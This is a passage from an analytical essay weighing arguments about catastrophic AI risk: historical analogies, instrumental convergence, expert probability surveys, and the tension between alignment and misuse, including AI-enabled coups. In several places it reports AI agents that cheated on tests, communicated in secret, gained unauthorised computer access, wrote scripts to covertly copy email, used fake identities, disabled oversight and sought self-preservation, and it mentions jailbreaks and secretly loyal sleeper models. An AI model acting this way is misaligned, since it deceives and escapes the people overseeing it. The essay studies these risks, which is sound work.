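Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* supports the premise with experience from environmental alarms. Its two authors have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, and have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, and worry more about what governments and criminals will do with them.

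However, a system can pursue a goal, in the sense used here, without wanting anything, so volition is the wrong test. Unlike a coal furnace, the agents that the Breakthrough essay itself describes communicated in secret, broke their instructions and covered up cheating.

This difference undermines the appeal to history. Cigarettes, car engines, dams and even MCAS can't look for another way to reach an outcome when somebody blocks the first. The record of such technologies contains almost no harm from contrary goals, but that would be true whether machines with goals were harmless or deadly, so the record isn't evidence that they are safe.

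Suppose a historian thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that highly capable AI systems with their own goals would cause a catastrophe, which means odds of one to nine. To update on the historical record using Bayes' rule, she multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely the record would be if such systems were catastrophic to how likely it would be if they were not. Two centuries of machines without goals would look the same in both cases, so the ratio is one, and her estimate should stay at 10 per cent however many accident reports she reads from that period.

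The prediction also depends on what we compare AI with. If an AI agent is more like a hired soldier than an engine, history contains a good deal of harm by agents who turned against the people they were meant to serve. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys and trained them as soldiers for their own protection. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took over the country, which they ruled until 1517. The comparison is far from perfect, because the Mamluks were people who would have wanted safety and wealth whatever their training, and AI systems may have no such wants. But we can't use the death tolls from smoking and driving to decide which comparison is better.

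### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI resembles earlier technology in how people adopt it and keep it under control. This argument does not depend on AI working like an engine inside. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they do not mean that AI is unimportant.

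"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work to use those products. The last step is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

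Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They cite software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The example shows why hospitals ought to be slow, but it is less comforting than they suggest, because these hospitals were already using the software on patients when outside researchers discovered how badly it worked.

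Slow adoption gives people time to find systems with bad goals. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. For systems that pass such early trials, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods engineers use elsewhere, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. They also expect badly controlled AI to lose money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

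The essay also helps explain the death tolls. When a plane crashes, everyone can see who built it and who flew it, and both companies suffer. With social media, the essay notes, it is extremely hard to show that a product caused a particular harm, so the company has less to fear. Over time, makers and regulators tend to fix the faults that cost makers money, while profitable or untraceable harms continue. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the more important risks of AI, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, to come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests. Their conclusion is close to that of the historical argument, except that they leave out military AI, where secrecy and competition may be at their worst.

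Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different, because more measurement would not reveal whether it will happen. The distinction is sound, but it is a poor reason to give a risk low priority. Astronomers tracked YR4 closely because they did not yet know whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy.

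*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence against the essay's argument.

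### How the reply has changed

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he still expects the main effects of AI to take decades. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, he and Kapoor explain that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs, not their view of misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from AI, whereas an attacker can use a new model at once. For misuse, they rely instead on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They point out that automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that defenders came to rely on these tools because they had access to them too.

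A developer's own agents can also do harm before any customer uses them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most were copies of a model that the company did not intend to release. This counts against the 2025 essay's claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but the company did not respond as the owners of the paperclip robot would.

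Narayanan and Kapoor discuss these incidents in their newsletter article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They blame OpenAI for inadequate precautions and argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they also write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that controlling more capable ones will require enough investment in better methods and in getting companies to use them. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic about this, and say that new evidence has changed their views on safety.

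These changes make their reply more accurate, but it no longer supports the second premise in the same way. In 2025 they predicted that ordinary business incentives would be the main thing keeping people in control. Now they predict that people will stay in control if companies and governments do several things that some of them have so far neglected. People have often managed this with other technologies, usually after a number of deaths, but that record can't show that they will do it in time with this one. The incidents have also continued. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

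### What the argument still supports

Even if the second premise holds only for technology without goals of its own, the argument still covers most of the technology people use. Cigarettes, fuels, cars and guns will go on killing people even if nothing new is invented. The argument also covers AI that people use for their own purposes, such as choosing advertisements, setting insurance premiums or selecting targets. An owner who profits from such a system has little reason to change it just because it hurts somebody else.

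The record also supports some optimism about minor contrary-goal harm. A delivery company gains nothing from software that refuses to deliver, so it will try to fix the software, as Boeing fixed MCAS. But Boeing needed two crashes to learn what was wrong, and people can learn this way only when the first failures are visible and leave them able to respond.

The yearly death tolls also allow a comparison of the two kinds of harm. Tobacco, road crashes and the lowest estimate for fossil fuels add up to about 11 million deaths a year, with some double counting of smokers who also breathed dirty air. An AI system with its own goals would cause as many expected deaths if it had about a one in 730 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The history of cigarettes and cars does not show whether the real chance is higher or lower.

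Those 11 million deaths are a good reason for a health minister to spend more on tobacco control than on controlling rogue software, but hardly any of them involve AI. Someone regulating AI needs to compare the harm that obedient AI systems will do with the harm that disobedient ones will do, and past death tolls don't measure either.

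## The argument that advanced AI will break the pattern

A cigarette can't look for a way round a smoking ban, but a capable AI agent might look for a way round whatever its owners do to stop it. People who expect AI to depart from the record of earlier technology usually rely on five premises:

1. People will build AI agents that are more capable than humans at most tasks.
2. Some of those agents will have goals that their makers did not choose.
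3. Power helps with most goals, so such agents will tend to seek it.
4. People may be unable to correct them.
5. The loss could be permanent.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that without special precautions even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to break into other computers. The robot can't win games while off, and it could play better with more computing power. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

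In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps held. He gave a 65 per cent chance that building sufficiently capable agents would be possible and affordable by 2070, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent that safe agents would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some agents would seek power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent that this would disempower nearly everyone, and 95 per cent that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10. The result is sensitive to each of the six guesses, and raising both of the 40 per cent figures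 to 60 would bring it to about 12 per cent.

### Agents more capable than people

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the year by which they gave this a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, from December 2024. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap between the two answers is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

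The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, doubts that the first premise makes sense. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of tools for particular problems, not a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Today's AI models do have uneven abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. But an agent doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. One that is superb at breaking into computers could do a great deal of damage even if it is very bad at counting.

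Evidence from 2025 and 2026 clearly supports the claim that AI is becoming more capable, but it can't show how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### Goals that nobody chose

Older versions of the argument treated an AI system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which would leave room for people. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) object that language models learn mainly by imitating what people have written, so whatever goals they acquire should look fairly human.

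Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI's imitation of human values may not need to be exact. She was answering the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that human values are fragile. He thought a powerful machine that had all of them except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this omission to leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory, a mistake that software trained on millions of photographs hardly ever makes. A system trained on human values might likewise end up only slightly off, and people already live with others whose values differ somewhat from their own. She makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right goals until people release it, because its real goals could be almost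 anything.

The comparison with faces works for models that learn by imitation. Since late 2024, however, developers have relied increasingly on a second stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Salib and Goldstein warned in May 2025 that this could pull models away from human-like goals. The attack on Hugging Face fourteen months later, which OpenAI blamed largely on reward hacking, fits their warning, because the agents were trying to get a pass rather than pursuing a slightly different version of justice.

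The second premise now has direct support, at least for small goals. An agent's goal of passing a test ends when the test does. There is no comparable evidence that any deployed system has a lasting goal for the world that its makers didn't give it.

### Whether power-seeking follows

Pinker thinks that people who fear ambitious machines confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. He sees no reason to expect the same of a machine without that history, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but Omohundro's chess player would seek more computers just to win more games, without any desire to dominate. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so if power is an effective means, a sufficiently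 intelligent system ought to find it.

A small example shows why power might help with so many goals. Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a road. The left branch leads to being switched off, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three other outcomes. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, the chance that its favourite outcome lies to the right is three in four. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first released in 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments the best course of action for most goals keeps more options open. The proof applies to agents that always take the best course of action, which real AI systems do not.

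The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by working out how a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would behave. He found that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency for it to acquire resources or improve itself, both of which are on Bostrom's list. Salib and Goldstein report his verdict that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

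Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer Gallow only in a footnote. They say that he deals mostly with single decisions, whereas a dangerous agent would make a long series of them, and that what he says about series doesn't contradict the thesis. Their reply is partly fair, because having more choices later is much of what people mean by power. But seizing control from humanity is only one of many plans that keep an agent's options open. An agent at the fork could turn right without harming anybody. Gallow's result therefore leaves a tendency that people should worry about, but little support for the claim that any badly chosen goal would probably lead to disaster.

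Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, objects that something is useful only in comparison with the alternatives. For example, an agent that books flights for a company needs one server, and a second might help when the first breaks down. Controlling every data centre in the world would add almost nothing to its bookings, and somebody would probably switch the agent off for trying, so an agent that compares its options sensibly would stop at two servers.

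Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make three replies to Sharadin. First, a sufficiently superior agent could take control so easily that even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. Second, an agent able to do many things at once needn't choose between booking flights and gathering power, even if booking flights is the more direct route to its goal. Third, some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", can never be completed in the way that "have fun tonight" can, so more resources always help.

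The reply about easy victories assumes much of what it needs to prove. If the agent is so far ahead that it can defeat humanity without sacrificing anything, the argument depends almost entirely on the first and fourth premises. An agent only somewhat more capable than people would run a real risk of losing. The point about endless goals is stronger, because companies have commercial reasons to build agents with such goals. A company would not tell a sales agent to stop once revenue is high enough, for example. Giving agents goals that can be completed may therefore make them less drawn to extreme measures, a precaution Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept.

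Grace is more doubtful about the idea of a goal. She agrees that companies will build "goal-directed" systems because customers want software that gets things done. But the argument for catastrophe requires a system that judges every option by how far it advances one fixed aim and takes any opportunity to advance it. A thermostat has a goal in a weak sense, but it doesn't try to acquire resources to keep the room warm. Grace imagines a household robot built from an enormous number of simple rules, such as raising its hands when it reaches the kitchen counter. It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so.

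Economic pressure might favour this weaker kind of system. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected methods. If single-minded software is hard to use safely, customers have a reason to avoid it. Grace thinks the market would still produce somewhat more single-mindedness than is good for society, since some of the damage would fall on other people.

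Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a similar objection, that training may produce a bundle of competing habits instead of one overriding goal. They reply that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that any system worth calling AGI will be able to plan, whether or not its designers built that in. They add that even habits could be dangerous. An AI could seek power without having a single overriding goal, as many people do, because training selects the habits that work, and grabbing power often works.

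Grace's essay usefully describes what the world would look like if she were right. AI systems would make plans and compete for business but rarely do anything shocking. The attack on Hugging Face was shocking, and the agents found several ways of passing their test that their makers had not foreseen, which is beyond the ability of her tidying robot. Yet nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought control for any purpose beyond the test. They gained access to other people's computers as a means to that end, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list laboratory cases from 2024 in which models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, but they caution that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what it is computing. The third premise therefore has some support where the power is modest and temporary, but hardly any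 where it is unlimited.

They also argue that the risk would be unacceptable even if every theory about power-seeking were wrong. If superintelligent aliens were on their way to earth, able to destroy humanity if they chose, finding mistakes in the arguments for their hostility would be little comfort. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Nobody has any influence over the aliens' upbringing, but developers train AI systems and can change the training if they notice it going wrong.

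### Correction and permanence

Pinker thinks engineers would notice if a machine took its instructions too literally. He argues that people who fear such a machine must believe that engineers are brilliant enough to build it but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. He also argues that a hostile system could do nothing without human help, since somebody would have to make its chips and connect it to machinery. He offered as further reassurance that no AI program had yet made a move towards taking over the laboratory.

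That last observation is out of date, because OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026. Testing is also less reassuring than it was. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Pinker's point about physical dependence has held up better. An agent that destroyed its human suppliers tomorrow would soon run out of electricity. An agent could try to pay people or deceive them into helping it, as Mythos 5 did with its fake identities, but the volunteer it pressured refused.

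In many accounts of how people could quickly lose control of AI, AI systems design ever better successors. Salib has argued that a rational system might decline to do this, because it would have no guarantee that a more capable successor would share its goals. People face the same problem when they build the system. This is a reason to expect a slower process, but only if the system cares more about its own goals than about the task of building a successor, and doesn't know how to pass those goals on.

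The recent incidents are evidence both for and against the fourth premise. People stopped the agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that known precautions would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI missed early signs of it, and methods that work on today's agents may fail on more capable ones. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

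No event of 2025 or 2026 is evidence about whether such a loss would be permanent. Extinction would be. A takeover that left people alive could be too, because AI systems lack some weaknesses of human rulers. Every human regime has eventually been weakened by ageing rulers, internal quarrels or stronger neighbours. The Mamluks, for example, held Egypt for 267 years and then lost it to the Ottomans. Software does not age, and an AI that controlled all the world's armies would have no stronger neighbours. It could still come into conflict with its own copies or make a ruinous mistake, so a permanent takeover is a reasonable fear but far from certain.

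### The break-even calculation

Suppose technology working as designed kills 10 million people a year, slightly below the 11 million in the earlier yearly comparison. Over 50 years that makes 500 million deaths. An AI system that killed everyone would cause 8 billion. The two expected tolls are equal when the probability of the AI catastrophe, over the same 50 years, is

500 million ÷ 8 billion = 6.25 per cent.

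This threshold depends on what counts as a loss. Tobacco mostly kills people late in life, while extinction would also kill every child. If a death from technology working as designed takes 15 years of life on average, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the threshold drops to about 2.3 per cent. It drops much further if people who would never be born also count. About 130 million babies are born each year, and the table's figures are based on that rate continuing for as long as humanity survives.

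| Who counts in the AI catastrophe | Number of people | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 16 |
| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 138 billion | 1 in 276 |
| Also everyone born in the next 10,000 years | 1.3 trillion | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | 130 trillion | About 1 in 260,000 |

The later rows count a million years of births but assume that smoking and pollution kill people for only 50 years. If as-designed harm also went on killing 10 million people a year for the whole million years, the threshold would return to about 7.7 per cent. The long view therefore favours concern about extinction only because extinction is permanent, while people can give up cigarettes. They probably can, but it is less clear that they could end a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to stay in power, or reverse the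 gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Either of these could also affect every later generation.

Some philosophers reject the later rows because they think nobody is harmed by never having existed. Others accept that future people matter but distrust the conclusions of the arithmetic. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom considered futures in which people settle other planets and run minds on computers. With numbers that large, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a billion people today. Critics compare this to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can promise a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. Most people would keep the wallet and conclude that something is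 wrong with the calculation.

A more practical complaint is that nobody has measured the probability used in the calculation. Pinker has said that disaster scenarios are easy to play out "in the probability-free zone of our imaginations". Assigning a number to such a scenario doesn't by itself ground it in evidence. But someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent doesn't need to count trillions of unborn people to justify concern, because 10 per cent is above the threshold in the first row. The dispute is then about the evidence for that estimate.

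### What experts estimate

The most widely quoted estimates come from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the median had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. According to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher.

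Small changes in wording have produced odd results. In 2023 other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome caused by people's *inability to control* AI. That is only one way AI could cause it, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10 per cent instead of 5. Different people answered the two versions, and naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint that the survey's framing of the question encourages alarming answers.

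The results also depend on who responds. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about one in ten responded. Worried people may have been more likely to take part, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that nearly everyone who took the survey answered the questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect of strong self-selection can be. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median of around 50 per cent to a similar question before it began. The researcher survey may also be biased the other way, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less and were probably under-represented. All the answers predate the agent attacks of 2026.

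In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its expert panel a more precise question. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts who answered in several rounds in late 2025, uses a much looser definition, under which a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is enough.

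| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | The same | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is slow | More than a tenth of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

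The study of 272 experts isn't in the table because they rated 24 risks separately. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. That figure isn't comparable with the 10 per cent from AI Impacts, which refers to the end of human control, because a catastrophic outcome in this study could be much less severe.

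A catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could kill anywhere from about 800 million people to all 8 billion. A 10 per cent chance of one therefore means 80 million to 800 million expected deaths, a range that includes the 500 million from as-designed harm. With slow progress, the range is 16 million to 160 million, well below that figure. The panel's answers thus suggest that as-designed harm has the larger toll if AI remains an assistant to human workers, but they don't settle which is larger if AI soon matches the best of those workers.

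None of the main questions separates harm from AI acting on contrary goals from other kinds of harm. An engineered virus released by terrorists, or a war fought with obedient AI weapons, would count towards the totals as much as a machine that escaped control. Portfolio's account of the December 2024 survey suggests that researchers worry more often about what people will do with AI than about AI's own goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, around 70 per cent about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, authoritarian control and inequality, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. This is consistent with half of them giving the worst outcome a probability of 10 per cent or more, since people can worry more often about a likely harm and still think an unlikely one would be worse.

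Individual estimates vary even more than the surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from two computer scientists, less than 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun and 99.9 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures from other researchers, including 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams assumed there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his figure is partly an argument for those measures.

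Expertise doesn't seem to narrow the range of estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which may explain some of the low estimates. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to study those concepts, so the high estimates of those who have studied them aren't neutral either. AI models' estimates vary much less than the researchers' do. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models, the median answer was 10 per cent, nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, and most models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the published surveys.

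## Whether preventing one kind of harm increases the other

Most plans for keeping AI from pursuing its own goals depend on alignment, but an AI that reliably does what people want will also do what a dictator wants. The philosopher Simon Friederich made this argument in 2023, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung developed it into a dilemma. They imagine an AGI that could overpower humanity. If its goals differ from what its makers intended, it may take control, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. If its goals match, the people it obeys could use it to take control. They count this as misuse even when those people are the AGI's designers, so it would be as-designed harm on the largest possible scale.

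### Alignment with everyone

Friederich argued that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want, so operators who want to subjugate other people can use it for that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this follows only if the alignment target leaves somebody out. If the system were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to ignore, so alignment doesn't by definition increase the risk of misuse.

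This reply defeats the definitional argument but doesn't help an engineer much, because people want incompatible things. Suppose an AI system controls a dam. Rice farmers upstream want the water in August, and so does a town downstream. A system aligned with both needs a rule for dividing the water in a dry year, and whoever writes the rule has power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise another practical problem: people can retrain a system after its makers have finished with it. Someone could retrain a system built to serve everyone so that a week later it serves one general.

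Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might care enough about people not to overthrow them, yet follow orders too unreliably for anyone to use it to establish a dictatorship. But a partly aligned system could also pose both dangers, obeying well enough to help one person release a virus while still being likely to seize power for itself later.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system shares the goals that people have now, from *dynamic* alignment, in which its goals change as theirs do. Suppose a woman who wants a neat lawn trains a robot gardener to want one too. She later decides to grow potatoes instead and digs a trench for them. A statically aligned robot fills in the trench and sows grass, while a dynamically aligned one fetches the seed potatoes.

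Dynamic alignment is clearly better for the gardener, but it would also be better for a dictator. His allies this year may be his rivals next year, and a robot army that shared only his old goals would keep protecting those former allies. Static alignment makes long schemes harder, but it becomes misalignment whenever people change their minds. It isn't clear which kind present methods produce. Training a model to follow any instruction seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it towards a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

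### How alignment techniques help people misuse AI

Whether alignment makes misuse more likely in practice depends on the techniques developers use. One of the most common is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards replies that the second rates highly. In a variant called *constitutional AI*, an AI model makes the comparisons. Developers usually want the trained model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

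Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to poisoners as well as pharmacists, so only its harmlessness training prevents it from helping a poisoner. Users can easily bypass that training with specially worded requests, known as *jailbreaks*, and a small amount of further training can remove it. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method it introduced makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

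Another technique, *representation engineering*, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. For example, researchers can find the pattern of activity associated with honesty and strengthen it to make the model more honest, or insert the opposite pattern to make it more deceptive.

The methods someone can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can type a request can try a jailbreak. Retraining requires either a service that the developer offers or the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only developers now have, unless they publish the weights or somebody steals them. Developers can use every method, and a government could force them to do so on its behalf.

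Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the question speculative. They reason that people could not carry out a long plan with a system they could not direct. The 2025 espionage campaign fits this reasoning on a small scale, because the attackers needed Claude to follow instructions and lost time when it exaggerated its findings. In two early studies, people with a language model did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people who had only the internet, but developers' tests suggest that newer models are more useful.

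The argument is stronger as a warning about aligned AI than as a complaint about safety researchers. Companies would train models to follow instructions even if nobody worried about safety, because customers don't want a model that ignores them. Giving up alignment research today would therefore prevent little misuse. It might prevent more misuse of future systems if alignment research could make them obey reliably and ordinary commercial training could not, because the research would then help a would-be dictator as much as anyone.

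Some safety research largely avoids the problem because it doesn't aim to give people finer control over a system's goals. *Robustness* research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it is given unusual or hostile inputs. Success would make jailbreaks harder, but it could also make a badly chosen goal harder to change. Research on *AI control* looks for ways to get useful work from a system that may be hostile, for example by having another model check each command before it runs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like more research of this kind, which they call "worst-case AI safety".

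### Coups without cooperation

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor of Germany. Many civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days because he couldn't run the country without its clerks and railwaymen.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation to seize or keep power. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone planning it.

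An AI system's loyalty to one person could be open, as when a president insists that military robots put his orders above everyone else's, or it could be secret. Suppose AI systems do most of a company's research and answer only to its chief executive. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to the one after it. Years later an army might buy robots that pass its tests but still obey him. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

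A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or find gaps in a constitution. It might not need to control a whole army, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they consider the risk about as important as an AI takeover but much more neglected. *Extreme power concentration* also calls the risk neglected and names only three organisations that do much of the work on it, including its author's own.

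*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI would make a ruler safer. Governments keep people in line partly with prison and partly by winning their support. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and it has no feelings for the regime, so its loyalty, on this view, is "no loyalty at all". AI would also put many citizens out of work and turn them against the ruler. But a ruler has to threaten or reward people because they have interests of their own, and a fully aligned system would have none that conflicted with his. The objection is much stronger if alignment fails, because the ruler would then have given weapons to machines he couldn't control.

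*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do this by arguing that strikes and mutinies wouldn't work against a ruler who didn't need workers or soldiers. But their argument requires AI and robots that can do nearly all of those people's work, and no country has them. As long as military drones need human mechanics and lorry drivers, someone attempting a coup would have much the same trouble with strikes as Kapp did.

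A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that preventing coups might do more harm than good if rule by a small group is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and a coup would end the race that makes a takeover likely. Another participant replied that most people would oppose a coup leader, so he would have to rely on AI systems with few people to supervise them. This would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves. If the systems gave him power anyway, the participant argued, alignment had probably been going well and an AI takeover had been unlikely from the start.

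The reply is convincing about a coup in a world where alignment is working. It is less convincing if the systems are misaligned but waiting to act. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful, so people might spend years under a ruler who only thought he was in charge.

### Systems that refuse their owners

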